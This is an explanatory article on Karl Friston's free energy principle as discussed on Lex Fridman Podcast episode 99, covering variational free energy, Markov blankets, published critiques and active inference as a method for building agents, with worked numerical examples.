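# Karl Friston on the free energy principle: Lex Fridman Podcast #99 (2020)

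## The episode and the free energy principle

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of things that stay distinct from their surroundings. Under this principle, any such thing, whether a cell or a brain, behaves as if it were minimising one quantity, variational free energy, and an observer can interpret this behaviour as inference about the outside world. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, first proposed it as a theory of how the cerebral cortex responds to stimuli, then extended it to the whole brain and later to everything that exists.

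Friston studied natural sciences at Cambridge, trained as a doctor and psychiatrist, and became known for his work in brain imaging. He invented statistical parametric mapping, a standard method for finding which parts of a scanned brain respond to a task, and dynamic causal modelling, which estimates how brain regions influence one another. Lex Fridman, who has a background in machine learning, interviewed him for *Karl Friston* (2020), episode 99 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released on 28 May. The conversation lasts 89 minutes. Brain imaging and brain-computer interfaces take up most of the first half, the free energy principle begins at 43:05, and the two turn to the meaning of life at 1:24:29. They discuss how one might build self-aware artefacts and artificial general intelligence (AI with competence across the whole range of human tasks), but neither raises the risks of AI.

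Friston describes a trade-off in brain imaging. Scanners that track blood flow locate activity to within a few millimetres but lag by seconds, while electrical and magnetic recordings follow activity by the millisecond but locate it less precisely. He says he is "ambivalent" about brain-computer interfaces. Deep brain stimulation already helps people with Parkinson's disease, but by his account the interfaces of 2020 carried only "bits per second", like very slow Morse code, and he considers that far too little to restore sight or cure paraplegia. More bandwidth might not be enough, and he compares the task to steering the weather with satellites that can disturb only small parts of it. He concedes that much of his scepticism may come from ignorance.

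### Existence as a problem of inference

When Fridman asks what the principle is, Friston answers that surviving in a changing world is also a problem in statistics. He says one can read "the probability of existing as the evidence that you exist", and all the mathematics of inference can then be used to describe what a thing does. Anything separate from its environment will look as if it is trying to maximise the evidence for its own existence. Friston calls this self-evidencing.

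With the words "look as if", Friston avoids claiming that a cell calculates anything. He also says that the principle does not explain why a particular thing exists. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) explains that many biological theories describe what things must do to exist, whereas the principle takes their existence as given and describes what they must then do. This is why Friston can apply it to a drop of oil as readily as to an animal, and why he admits later in the episode that it is close to a tautology.

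In *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) call the theory "influential and controversial" and word its claim more guardedly. They apply it to any self-organising system that can be statistically separated from its environment and that maintains itself at a non-equilibrium steady state, meaning that the probabilities of its states stay constant although the system never settles into equilibrium. Under this version, the principle covers "anything that exists", as Friston puts it to Fridman, only if everything that exists meets both conditions.

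Opinion on the principle is still divided. Maxwell Ramstead, an honorary research fellow at University College London, called it polarising in the abstract of his September talk, the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026). He thinks it can be extremely useful but has in some respects "yet to live up to the hype". Supporters have offered it as an empirical principle, a theory of consciousness and a metaphysics of mind, among other things, and he finds it hard to see how it could be all of these at once.

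### Surprise, evidence and free energy

The mathematics starts from a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution, p(s, o), over hidden causes, s, and the sensations they produce, o. This distribution is the product of a prior and a likelihood. The prior, p(s), gives the probability of each cause before any sensation arrives. The likelihood, p(o | s), gives the probability of each sensation given a particular cause.

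Adding up p(s, o) over every possible cause gives p(o), the probability of the sensation under the model. Statisticians call this the model evidence, because a model gains support by giving high probability to what actually happened. Surprise, or surprisal, is its negative logarithm, −ln p(o), so high evidence means low surprise. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* gives the example of an elephant in an office, a sight with very low probability and therefore high surprise. Surprise in this sense measures how improbable an event is under a particular model, so it changes if the model changes and need not involve any feeling.

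Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the correct belief about the cause s of a sensation o, as p(s | o) = p(s, o) / p(o). The denominator is hard to compute because it is a sum over every combination of causes. Fifty yes-or-no unknowns have about a quadrillion combinations, and a real environment has far more than fifty unknowns. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, concludes that a brain that works by inference has to approximate the posterior.

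Variational free energy is a score for approximate beliefs. Take any belief q(s) about the hidden causes and compute

F = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / p(s, o) ),

where the sum runs over the causes. The formula needs the belief and the generative model but not p(o), and for beliefs of a simple enough form the calculation is manageable. Replacing p(s, o) with p(s | o) p(o) shows what the score measures:

F = −ln p(o) + KL( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ).

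The first term is surprise. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the belief and the true posterior, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Free energy can therefore never be lower than surprise, and the gap between them is the error in the belief. Replacing p(s, o) with p(o | s) p(s) instead gives

F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s) ) − Σ q(s) ln p(o | s),

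or complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy is how well it accounts for the sensation. The best belief explains what has arrived without moving further than it must.

In machine learning, the same quantity with its sign reversed is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Researchers maximise it to train variational autoencoders, neural networks that learn to generate data like their training examples. Friston makes this connection in the episode but speaks loosely, treating the bound and the evidence as one quantity. The ELBO equals the logarithm of the evidence only when the belief is exactly right.

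Free energy and its use in explaining perception both predate Friston. Kenny credits Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators with seeing that approximate inference amounts to optimising free energy, and traces the idea of perception as unconscious inference to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz. Friston extended the account to action.

### A cell looking for food

Friston says he pictures a single-celled organism when he thinks about the principle. A made-up example of such a cell shows the different roles of perception and action. Suppose the cell's generative model assigns a probability of 0.8 to being near food and 0.2 to being far from it. The cell can sense a chemical that food gives off. The probability of sensing nothing is 0.1 near food and 0.9 far away. Words like "belief" and "expect" are shorthand here for probabilities that the cell's internal state encodes.

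The cell senses nothing. Under the model, the probability of this is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so the surprise is −ln 0.26 = 1.35 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. By Bayes' rule, the probability of being far from food is now 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69. The table shows the free energy of that belief and of three others. Inaccuracy is negative accuracy. Figures after the first column are in nats and are rounded separately.

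| Belief that food is far | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Free energy | Excess over surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (the prior) | 0 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 0.08 |
| 0.69 (the posterior) | 0.57 | 0.78 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 1.00 (certainty) | 1.61 | 0.11 | 1.71 | 0.37 |

Keeping the prior adds no complexity but explains the missing chemical badly. Jumping to certainty explains it almost perfectly but adds too much complexity. The posterior gives the lowest free energy, which equals the surprise. No change of belief can reduce it further, because the cell still senses nothing, which is improbable under this model.

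The cell can lower the surprise itself only by moving. If it swims to where it senses the chemical, that sensation has a probability of 0.74 and a surprise of 0.30. Free energy also falls to 0.30 once the cell updates its belief that it is near food to a probability of 0.97. Perception brings free energy down to the level of surprise, while action can lower surprise itself by changing the sensation. This is the core of active inference, the account on which perception and action both minimise free energy.

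The example does not mention a reward. Instead, the cell moves towards food because the prior in its model makes food likely. Kenny describes this as explaining action without bringing in goals, rewards or utility functions from outside. It also means that low surprise goes with survival only if the model gives high probability to the conditions in which the organism can live. If the same cell had a prior of 0.9 for being far from food, sensing nothing would have a probability of 0.82 and a surprise of only 0.20, and the cell could starve while having excellent evidence for its model.

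Friston applies the same idea to people when he answers a question about the meaning of life. He says people act to fulfil their beliefs about what kind of person they are, and that they pick up those beliefs early, often from bedtime stories. He says his own script was a mixture of Einstein and Sherlock Holmes.

### Two kinds of free energy

Friston's later work contradicts one claim he makes in the episode. He says that large molecules assemble themselves by settling into the shape that minimises their thermodynamic free energy, and that "thermodynamic free energy is just the negative ELBO". He calls the two "the same mathematical construct". In a footnote to their 2022 paper, Friston and colleagues say that variational free energy is not the same kind of free energy as the one in statistical mechanics.

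Variational free energy resembles the free energy of physics only in its mathematical form. In physics, free energy is the energy a system has available to do work, such as pushing a piston. Helmholtz's version is U − TS, the internal energy minus the temperature times the entropy. Variational free energy is an average "energy", the mean of −ln p(s, o) under the belief, minus the entropy of the belief. The physical energy is measured in joules and depends on how the system's molecules are arranged, while the variational "energy" is a logarithm of probabilities in a model.

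The 2022 footnote depends on the entropy term in variational free energy, which is the entropy of a belief about things outside the system, not of the system's own internal states. According to Friston and colleagues, minimising variational free energy raises the entropy of the belief and usually lowers that of the internal states. In the cell example, moving from the prior to the posterior after sensing nothing raises the entropy of the belief from 0.50 to 0.62 nats. This increase is extra uncertainty about where the food is, and nobody could work out from it how disordered the molecules inside the cell are or how much work the cell could do.

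Kenny writes that Friston often conflated thermodynamic and variational free energy in his early papers, that this confused many readers, and that active inference does not need the conflation. He does describe a case in which the two would coincide. If the microscopic states of a brain at thermal equilibrium follow a known distribution, and the outside world then holds some of the sensory neurons in a fixed condition, the resulting extra thermodynamic free energy has exactly the formula of a variational free energy. Kenny calls the idea speculative, and it works only because its hidden variables are states of the brain itself, whereas in the cell example the hidden variable is the location of food.

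Researchers have continued to look for physical interpretations of variational free energy. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) notes that such hypotheses are worth exploring because brains are, among other things, thermodynamic systems. *A thermoinformational formulation for the description of neuropsychological systems* (2025) reports both a Helmholtz-style free energy and variational free energy for the same five-second stretches of EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp. The first was calculated directly from the observed distribution of brain states, while the second required a generative model with priors, and the paper treats them as measures of different things. The question of a physical interpretation hardly arises in statistics and machine learning. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (2020) explains that variational free energy serves in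 those fields as an error measure for approximate inference, whether or not it corresponds to anything physical.

Because variational and Helmholtz free energy are different quantities, Friston needs a separate argument that things which persist behave as if they minimise the variational kind. If the two were the same, the second law of thermodynamics would provide much of that argument, since a system that relaxes towards equilibrium at a fixed temperature and volume lowers its Helmholtz free energy, and every such system would be performing inference. Friston and colleagues base their argument on the equations of motion of a system that keeps returning to the same characteristic states, together with a statistical boundary between its inside and its outside.

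## Markov blankets and the argument from existence to inference

### The oil drop

Oil in water forms drops, each with a surface that separates it from the water. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Friston asks why the surface persists and why the oil does not "just dissolve into solvent". He approaches this by asking what must be true of the drop, given that it persists, whereas a chemist would describe the forces between molecules. He starts with the surface because the boundary defines the thing that exists.

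Friston describes the boundary by listing which states do not depend on which others. He says there are "four kinds of states in any given universe that contains anything". A state is any quantity that describes the system at a given moment, such as a position or a concentration. Internal states lie inside the surface and external states lie outside it. The surface consists of sensory and active states, which together form the Markov blanket. The table uses a single cell to show which states can influence which others.

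| States | In a cell | May respond directly to | May not respond directly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | The surroundings | Sensory, active | Internal |
| Sensory | The membrane | External, active | Internal |
| Active | Protein filaments under the membrane | Sensory, internal | External |
| Internal | The interior | Sensory, active | External |

The term "Markov blanket" comes from statistics, where it stands for a condition on probabilities:

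p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) p(external | blanket).

Once an observer knows the state of the blanket, learning about the inside reveals nothing more about the outside. The inside and outside can still be correlated. The inside of the food-seeking cell in the previous section is a good guide to whether food is near, but only because it reflects what has happened at the cell's surface.

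Friston calls active and internal states "autonomous" because external states do not act on them directly. This is a weaker sense of the word than usual, since external states still affect them through the sensory states. By his account, even an oil drop has autonomous states, and they look as if they are minimising variational free energy. He says this could take one "into the realms of panpsychism", the view that everything has a mind or something like it, since everything that exists would implicitly be making inferences. He calls this an interesting intellectual exercise and moves on to living things.

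### From random motion to free energy

In their 2022 paper, Friston and colleagues derive this result from an equation for the whole system, the drop and the water together:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω.

Here x is the list of all the states, f(x) is the flow (how fast and in what direction the states tend to change), and ω is random noise, such as the jostling of molecules.

They then express persistence by assuming a steady state with fixed probabilities p(x), so that wherever the system starts, it ends up among the same characteristic states. The surprise of a state is ℑ(x) = −ln p(x), which is high for states the system rarely visits.

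A standard result from statistical physics splits the flow of any such system into two parts. Without a correction term, which disappears when Γ and Q are constant, it is

f(x) = −Γ∇ℑ(x) + Q∇ℑ(x).

The symbol ∇ℑ stands for the direction in which surprise rises most steeply, and Γ for the strength of the noise. The gradient part, −Γ∇ℑ, pushes the system towards more probable states and so offsets the spreading that noise causes. The circulating part, Q∇ℑ, moves the system between states of equal surprise, like a walker circling a hill at constant height. This part, which physicists call solenoidal, keeps the steady state out of equilibrium.

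This step requires few assumptions, as the example of a bead on a spring shows. The spring pulls the bead back at a speed of kx when it is a distance x from rest, while noise of strength Γ shakes it. The bead's positions settle into a bell curve with variance Γ/k. Its surprise is kx²/(2Γ) plus a constant, and −Γ times the slope of the surprise is −kx, which is the pull of the spring. The bead "minimises surprise" only in the sense that one can rewrite the spring's pull in those terms. The example does not yet divide a system into an inside and an outside, and nothing in it resembles a belief.

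The partition into four kinds of states comes next. Suppose that active and internal states do not respond directly to external ones, and that the circulating flow does not link autonomous states to the rest. The motion of the autonomous states then depends only on the thing's own states:

d(autonomous)/dt = (Q − Γ) ∇ℑ(sensory, active, internal).

Here ∇ refers only to changes in the autonomous states, which drift towards combinations of sensory, active and internal states that are typical of the thing.

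Beliefs appear only in the last step. For every sensory state there is a most likely internal state, and there is also a probability distribution over external states. Friston and colleagues pair the two and "stipulatively define" the distribution as what the internal state encodes:

q(external) = p(external | sensory).

Because q is the correct posterior by definition, the Kullback-Leibler term in free energy is zero, so free energy equals surprise. F can therefore replace ℑ in the equation above, and the autonomous states can be described as descending free energy without any change in their motion.

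The inferential reading therefore rests on this stipulation. In the cell example, perception lowered free energy by closing the gap between the belief and the posterior, whereas here the gap is zero from the start. Friston and colleagues note that in ordinary variational inference only the gap contributes to the fall in free energy, while in their equation it contributes nothing. They ask whether talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing" and answer that the most likely paths of the autonomous states are also the paths of a Bayesian filter, an engineering method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy signals. The comparison with inference is therefore more than a choice of words. But they also note that the whole argument still works if the labels "inside" and "outside" are swapped, so the water tracks the drop just as much.

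A footnote in the same paper limits the straightforward version of the argument to "large particles with a nontrivial internal dynamics", because that version requires more internal states and more active states than sensory ones. An oil drop contains plenty of molecules, but it is harder to say which parts of its surface count as active, since water touches all of it.

### Influence and independence

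The derivation relies on two conditions. The influence condition, shown in the table, is that inside and outside do not act on each other directly. The independence condition is the equation for probabilities. The first seems to guarantee the second, and Friston claimed in a 2019 monograph that it does.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, prove that neither condition implies the other. One of their counterexamples has a single state of each kind and no direct link between inside and outside, yet the two remain dependent given the blanket's present state. This happens because the blanket's earlier states affected both sides, and those effects persist after the blanket has changed. Its present state therefore does not account for everything the two sides have in common.

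Biehl and colleagues also disprove the "free energy lemma" of Friston's original 2013 argument. According to the lemma, internal and active states descend a free energy in which the belief q depends on the internal states alone. They construct systems that meet both blanket conditions but for which no such belief exists. Even where one exists, it can be arbitrarily far from the correct posterior. Friston had argued that this gap must be zero because it does not change as the internal and active states change, but a constant gap can have any size.

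Newer versions, including the 2022 derivation, avoid these counterexamples by tying the belief to the most likely internal state instead of the actual one. Biehl and colleagues accept this but object that the most likely internal state is a function of the blanket, so it contains no information about the outside that the blanket lacks. They find it unclear why one should attribute the beliefs to the inside of the thing rather than to its surface.

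In February 2020, three months before the podcast appeared, Friston, Da Costa and Parr answered an earlier version of this critique in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They accept some of its observations as correct but say that none confounds the principle. They agree that the two conditions are separate, restrict the principle to systems that satisfy both, and admit that early papers did not make this explicit. Narrowing the claim saves the mathematics, but nobody can determine by definition alone how many real things meet both conditions.

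### How common blankets are

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) looked for both conditions in linear systems with weak coupling, which are about the simplest that could have them. When they counted only direct effects, the influences in the table produced a blanket. When they added effects that pass through two links, the inside and outside became dependent, and each blanket state that influences both contributed to the dependence. These contributions cancel only for particular values of the couplings. Some special layouts, such as a ring in which every influence runs one way, also avoid this dependence when coupling is weak.

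The condition on circulating flow was even harder to meet. In its strict form, it allows only chains in which each group of states acts on its neighbour exactly as the neighbour acts on it. Aguilera and colleagues consider such symmetry highly unusual for living things, which differ from their surroundings partly because the exchange between the two is uneven.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, replied with exact conditions for systems whose steady state is a bell curve. In the layout that Friston uses, a blanket exists exactly when the product of two matrices is zero. One matrix describes the circulating flow between external and sensory states, and the other describes the statistical dependence between sensory and internal states. In a large system whose parts interact only with their neighbours, most entries in both matrices are zero, so their product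 is very likely to be zero too. Heins and Da Costa leave open whether real systems are like this. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) argues that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones. That argument, and therefore the generality of the principle, depends on the sparse coupling conjecture, which its proponents have yet to prove.

Da Costa co-authored the 2022 derivation and both replies. In the introduction to his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), he recalls that when he first worked with Friston, the principle was "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous mathematical underpinnings, although Friston had made considerable progress towards them. Da Costa devoted his doctorate to supplying them.

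### Averages and histories

Aguilera and colleagues' other objection applies even when both conditions hold. The derivation shows that a system's average flow, taken over every occasion on which the blanket is in a given state, points down the slope of free energy. Several papers treat this average as the rate at which the most likely state changes, which is a different quantity. Such averages can mislead because they discard the system's history. For example, if a thermometer reads 15 degrees once in the morning, as the day warms, and once in the evening, as it cools, the average rate of change at that reading may be zero even though the temperature is changing both times.

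In simulations, Aguilera and colleagues tracked the most likely external state given the blanket and compared it with a variable that moved according to the average flow. The two soon diverged, even with very little noise. In weakly coupled systems, to a first approximation, they matched only if there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it. If this is typical, the free energy gradient is of little use for predicting what a particular organism will do next.

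Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, concede that the average flow differs from the flow of the average. They trace the error to "an unfortunate notational choice" in a 2020 paper and deny that the principle depends on it. They add that the principle does not settle whether systems really minimise free energy or people can merely describe them that way. This position is more modest than the one many readers would take from the podcast, although it fits Friston's repeated phrase "look as if".

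Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, also accepts the calculations but argues that the principle reveals little about linear systems because they merely settle towards a fixed point. He proposes describing a system by its path, its whole history over a period, instead of its state at one moment. The 2022 derivation by Friston and colleagues already contains part of this idea. It shows that if inside and outside do not influence each other directly, their paths are independent given the blanket's path and the starting state. This result requires no steady state and no condition on circulating flow. It also deals with the counterexamples of Biehl and colleagues because the observer now knows the shared history, but the observer needs a full record of the blanket over that period. Sakthivadivel's further claim, that such paths amount to a process of inference,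 is a conjecture.

### A test on chemical spots

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, cites Bruineberg and colleagues (2022), who argue that the literature on the free energy principle confuses a purely statistical pattern of independence with a boundary through which a thing and its surroundings act on each other. Friston and colleagues (2022) at least make their choice explicit by saying that they read "boundary" "in a statistical sense". On that reading, a visible surface such as a cell membrane is only a candidate for a Markov blanket, and someone has to check whether it has the required statistical independence.

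Pearson checked this in a computer model of two reacting and diffusing chemicals, in which spots of one chemical grow, divide, compete for the other chemical and die. For about 96,000 observations of spots, Pearson measured the average concentration in the core and in a ring just outside. Pearson then estimated how much information, in nats, each average gives about the other when something about the boundary is also known. With a perfect blanket, this figure would be zero.

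The dependence was 0.075 nats with no knowledge of the boundary. Knowing the flux, the net flow of each chemical across the boundary, raised it to 0.130 nats. Knowing the concentrations at the boundary lowered it only to 0.061 nats.

The rise is an example of what statisticians call a collider effect, in which knowing a common effect of two things makes them informative about each other. Flux depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides. Suppose, to simplify, that a certain flux means the inside is 3 units more concentrated than the outside. Anyone who knows the flux and learns that the inside is at 10 can then conclude that the outside is at 7, even if the two levels normally vary independently. Flux was therefore a poor choice of blanket. Concentration at the boundary is not a collider of this kind, but it removed only about a fifth of the dependence.

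Pearson then asked how much of the surrounding chemical field one must know before the inside gives no further information about what lies beyond. The table gives the remaining dependence in nats for bands of different widths, with the flux also known. For comparison, a typical spot has a radius of about 21 pixels. The starting figure is higher than 0.130 because Pearson measured the outside differently here, and values at or below zero are noise in the estimate.

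| Width of band | No band | 8 pixels | 16 pixels | 24 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Around empty patches | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

A band about one radius thick separates a spot from the field beyond it, but an even thinner band separates a patch of the same size that contains no spot. The separation comes from diffusion, which acts only over short distances, so it does not distinguish the spots as things.

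Pearson also computed a variational free energy for each spot, treating the outside as the hidden cause and the flux as the sensation. The free energy rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as one might expect if the spots were making inferences. A simple measure of how far a spot's profile was from the average profile followed almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93 over the life cycle. The free energy followed the expected pattern even though the model's equations contain no beliefs, so finding a sensible free energy for a system is not evidence that the system infers anything.

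The study has limits. Pearson tested one model at one setting, and that model is deterministic, whereas Friston's derivation starts from random noise. The measurements also reduce whole regions to a few numbers. This matters little for the inside and outside, because averaging cannot create a dependence that the full regions lack. It matters more for the boundary, where the concentrations at every point might screen off the inside from the outside better than Pearson's summary does. Finally, the test uses measurements from single moments. In a model like this one, the full history of concentrations along a fixed boundary, together with the starting state inside, determines what happens inside. A path-based blanket would therefore exist, but it would also exist around empty patches.

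None of this affects engineers who design an agent to minimise free energy from the start. Biehl and colleagues explicitly exempt such work because it assumes what the argument from existence is meant to prove.

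## Active inference as a way to build intelligent agents

### The sun and the tadpole

Building an intelligent agent takes more than a Markov blanket, because on Friston's account an oil drop has one. When he asks Fridman what separates the drop from a tadpole, Fridman suggests movement. Friston agrees, as long as the movement comes from the inside.

The sun fails this test. Friston compares its internal activity to a hot gas, whose uncoordinated motions average out. No overall pattern reaches the surface, so the sun cannot move itself. A tadpole's internal states are organised enough for their effects to add up, so it can swim. Friston also counts speaking, walking and secreting fluids as movement, and says there is "no other way that you can change the universe". He does not say how organised the internal states must be, so it is unclear how to classify borderline cases.

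Movement also changes what an animal senses. A tadpole can follow a chemical gradient and so choose its next sensations, whereas an oil drop receives whatever the water brings. Friston describes feeding as an experiment in which a creature whose model implies that it likes food can test that hypothesis by finding some and eating it.

Friston therefore criticizes the machine learning of 2020. He says that deep learning of the "data mining" kind had ignored movement because its practitioners believed they could already see everything through big data. Fridman suggests that such systems resemble the oil drop. Friston agrees but adds that this drop is exposed to nearly all the data it needs. He exempts robotics and perhaps active vision, in which a system moves a camera to choose what it samples. He could also have exempted reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to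 collect reward, so its actions help determine its data. By 2015, such agents had learned to play Atari games from the screen.

### Planning as inference

Friston says that an agent can plan only if its model includes the future consequences of its own actions, and he calls this planning as inference. Variational free energy cannot score a plan directly, because it depends on sensations the agent has not yet had. Active inference therefore uses expected free energy, G, which averages over the outcomes that the model predicts. Friston alludes to G when Fridman asks about the meaning of life. He is tempted to answer "as a physicist" and names the free energy he expects to follow from his behaviour.

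In a simple form,

G(plan) = KL( q(o | plan) ‖ p̂(o) ) + Σ q(s | plan) H[ p(o | s) ].

The first term, risk, is the divergence of the outcomes the model predicts under the plan, q(o | plan), from the outcomes the agent prefers, p̂(o). The second term, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty (entropy, H) about the outcome that would remain if the agent knew the hidden cause. Plans with lower G are better.

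After sensing nothing, the food-seeking cell from the first section put the probability of being near food at about 0.3. Suppose that this probability stays at 0.3 if the cell does not move and rises to 0.7 if it swims away, and that the cell's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to sensing the chemical and 0.1 to sensing nothing. As before, the chemical signal is right nine times in ten. A third plan takes the cell to murky water, where food is just as likely but the signal is right only six times in ten.

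| Plan | Probability of sensing the chemical | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 1.24 |
| Move to clear water | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Move to murky water | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1.10 |

Clear water scores best by a wide margin. Murky water offers the same chance of food but scores almost as badly as staying put. Rearranging the formula shows one reason. G also equals the average surprise of the predicted outcomes under the cell's preferences, minus the information the cell expects to gain about its location. That gain is 0.32 nats in clear water and 0.02 nats in murky water. G therefore accounts for both getting what the cell prefers and finding out where it is.

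The cell's preferences are written as a prior belief that it is the kind of cell that usually senses the chemical. In the earlier example, one prior both described the surroundings and drove the cell towards food. Planning needs two distributions, one for what the cell predicts (a 0.34 chance of sensing the chemical if it stays) and one for what it prefers (a 0.9 chance). Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, note that such a preference distribution can be read as an exponentiated reward. On that reading, preferences of 0.9 for the chemical and 0.1 for nothing make the reward for sensing the chemical ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the reward for sensing nothing.

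### The dark room

One objection to the free energy principle is that organisms that minimise surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark discuss this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), which they wrote as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. They borrowed the format from the prologue to Arthur Eddington's *Space, Time and Gravitation*, a book that Friston tells Fridman his father loved.

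They reply that surprise depends on a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that agents have prior beliefs, some innate, such as an aversion to dehydration, and some learned. Given most agents' beliefs, a long stay in a dark room is very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might be an exception.

The cell's version of a dark room is a spot where it is certain to sense nothing. Ambiguity there is zero, but the risk is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30, so this predictable place scores worse than all three plans in the table. If we swap the preferences so that the cell prefers sensing nothing, G drops to 0.11 and the cell would stay in the dark, like the bat.

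Prior preferences explain why an agent leaves the room but not why it explores, and *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats these as separate questions. Expected free energy (G) offers an explanation for exploration. Even a cell with no preference between the two outcomes would assign a higher G to the dark spot (0.69) than to clear water (0.38), because it can learn nothing in the dark.

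The reply works, but it lets the theory accommodate anything an animal does, because somebody can always write down a prior under which that behaviour is unsurprising. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark-room problem as several concerns, including whether the theory has any empirical content when applied to very general domains. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* defends the principle against a recent version of the objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. It accepts that one must work out what an organism minimises case by case, because models differ between species and between individuals, which means the predictions come from the particular model.

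### The recipe

Friston concedes to Fridman that the free energy principle by itself is "as vacuous as most tautological theories". Things exist because they minimise their free energy, and they minimise it because they exist. He compares the principle to natural selection, which he considers beautiful and undeniably true but no help in explaining why anyone has legs and eyes. Nobody could build something using either theory alone.

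Natural selection inspired genetic algorithms, which solve problems by varying and selecting candidate solutions, and Friston thinks his principle can also yield a method for building intelligent agents. The engineer writes down a generative model of the desired machine, covering the causes in its world and the sensations they produce. The model determines a free energy, whose gradients give the directions in which the machine's states should change. The engineer then builds a computer and a robot that follow those gradients downhill. Friston calls this mathematically easy, and says "the big problem is writing down the generative model". The model defines what the machine will be, just as an animal's particular body and brain define what natural selection has produced.

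A successful machine would therefore show that somebody had found a good model and an efficient way to use it, but it would do little to confirm the free energy principle. The practical case for active inference depends on whether its way of specifying and running models works better than the alternatives.

### What differs from reinforcement learning

The main alternative to active inference is reinforcement learning. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, De Vries (2026) sees two advantages to active inference. Reinforcement learning usually needs a hand-designed reward function, and it is notoriously hard to write one that captures good behaviour in every situation a robot might meet. It also tends to treat exploration as an extra, whereas expected free energy includes it from the start.

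The advantage on rewards is smaller than it sounds, because if preferences are exponentiated rewards, somebody still has to choose them or devise a way for the agent to learn them. A badly chosen preference will mislead an agent just as a badly chosen reward would. On exploration, de Vries acknowledges that several kinds of reinforcement learning already represent uncertainty and seek information. The difference is whether these abilities are part of the core objective or added to it.

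The difference is easier to see in a T-shaped maze, one of three test environments that Nuijten and colleagues used. A reward lies in one of two arms, and a cue elsewhere in the maze reveals which. A planner that compares fixed sequences of moves by expected reward gains nothing from visiting the cue, because its later moves can't depend on what it sees there. Expected free energy includes a value for the information the cue provides. But a reward-maximising planner that can adapt its later moves to what it observes would also visit the cue, because knowing the right arm brings more reward.

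Minimising variational free energy does not automatically produce this kind of planning either. Earlier programs computed G with special procedures such as tree search. Nuijten and colleagues prove that if the engineer adds three "epistemic priors" to the model, ordinary variational free energy equals the average G of the plans plus a penalty for complexity. The priors favour plans that keep many future states open, states that give clear observations, and observations that help the agent learn its model's unknown parameters. The last prior adds a third term to G, novelty, which lowers G for plans from which the agent expects to learn.

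A follow-up paper, *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026), shows that a further correction is necessary. An agent that plans by assuming it will reach its goal can become too optimistic. If it assumes that it will be rich, for example, buying a lottery ticket looks like an excellent plan, because the assumption makes a winning draw seem likely. The correction stops the agent from counting on luck that its actions cannot produce. In three grid worlds, planning with all the corrections did better than versions that lacked either the planning correction or the epistemic ones. Engineers therefore have to be careful in assembling the unified objective that de Vries recommends.

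Akgül, Baykal and colleagues write in *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) that active inference "has not delivered major practical gains" in state-of-the-art reinforcement learning, and that attempts to apply it have largely rederived familiar exploration methods. Their algorithm adds ideas from active inference to a type of reinforcement learning that predicts the whole range of possible returns. Across 19 simulated control tasks, it had the best average rank in each of three benchmark suites, ahead of a version without the added component. But the algorithm does not explicitly include expected free energy, so its success does not support using it to plan.

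### AXIOM

*AXIOM* (2025) comes closer to following Friston's recipe. Its developers, among them researchers at the company VERSES, observe that active inference models are "usually crafted for a single task", and they set out to build one that could learn many games from the screen. The agent uses no neural networks. Its generative model has four parts:

- The slot model groups pixels into objects, each with a position, colour and shape.
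- The identity model sorts the objects into types, so that what the agent learns about one ball applies to others.
- The transition model holds a shared library of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing.
- The recurrent model predicts which motion comes next, and whether a reward follows, from the agent's action and the nearest other object.

Each part starts small and grows as the agent adds a component whenever no existing one explains a new observation well enough. Every 500 frames, the agent tries merging components of the recurrent model and keeps the mergers that lower expected free energy. Merging lets it generalise from a few events, for instance to the rule that it always loses points when a ball hits the bottom of the screen. To act, it simulates the results of many action sequences and picks the one with the best combination of expected reward and information gain.

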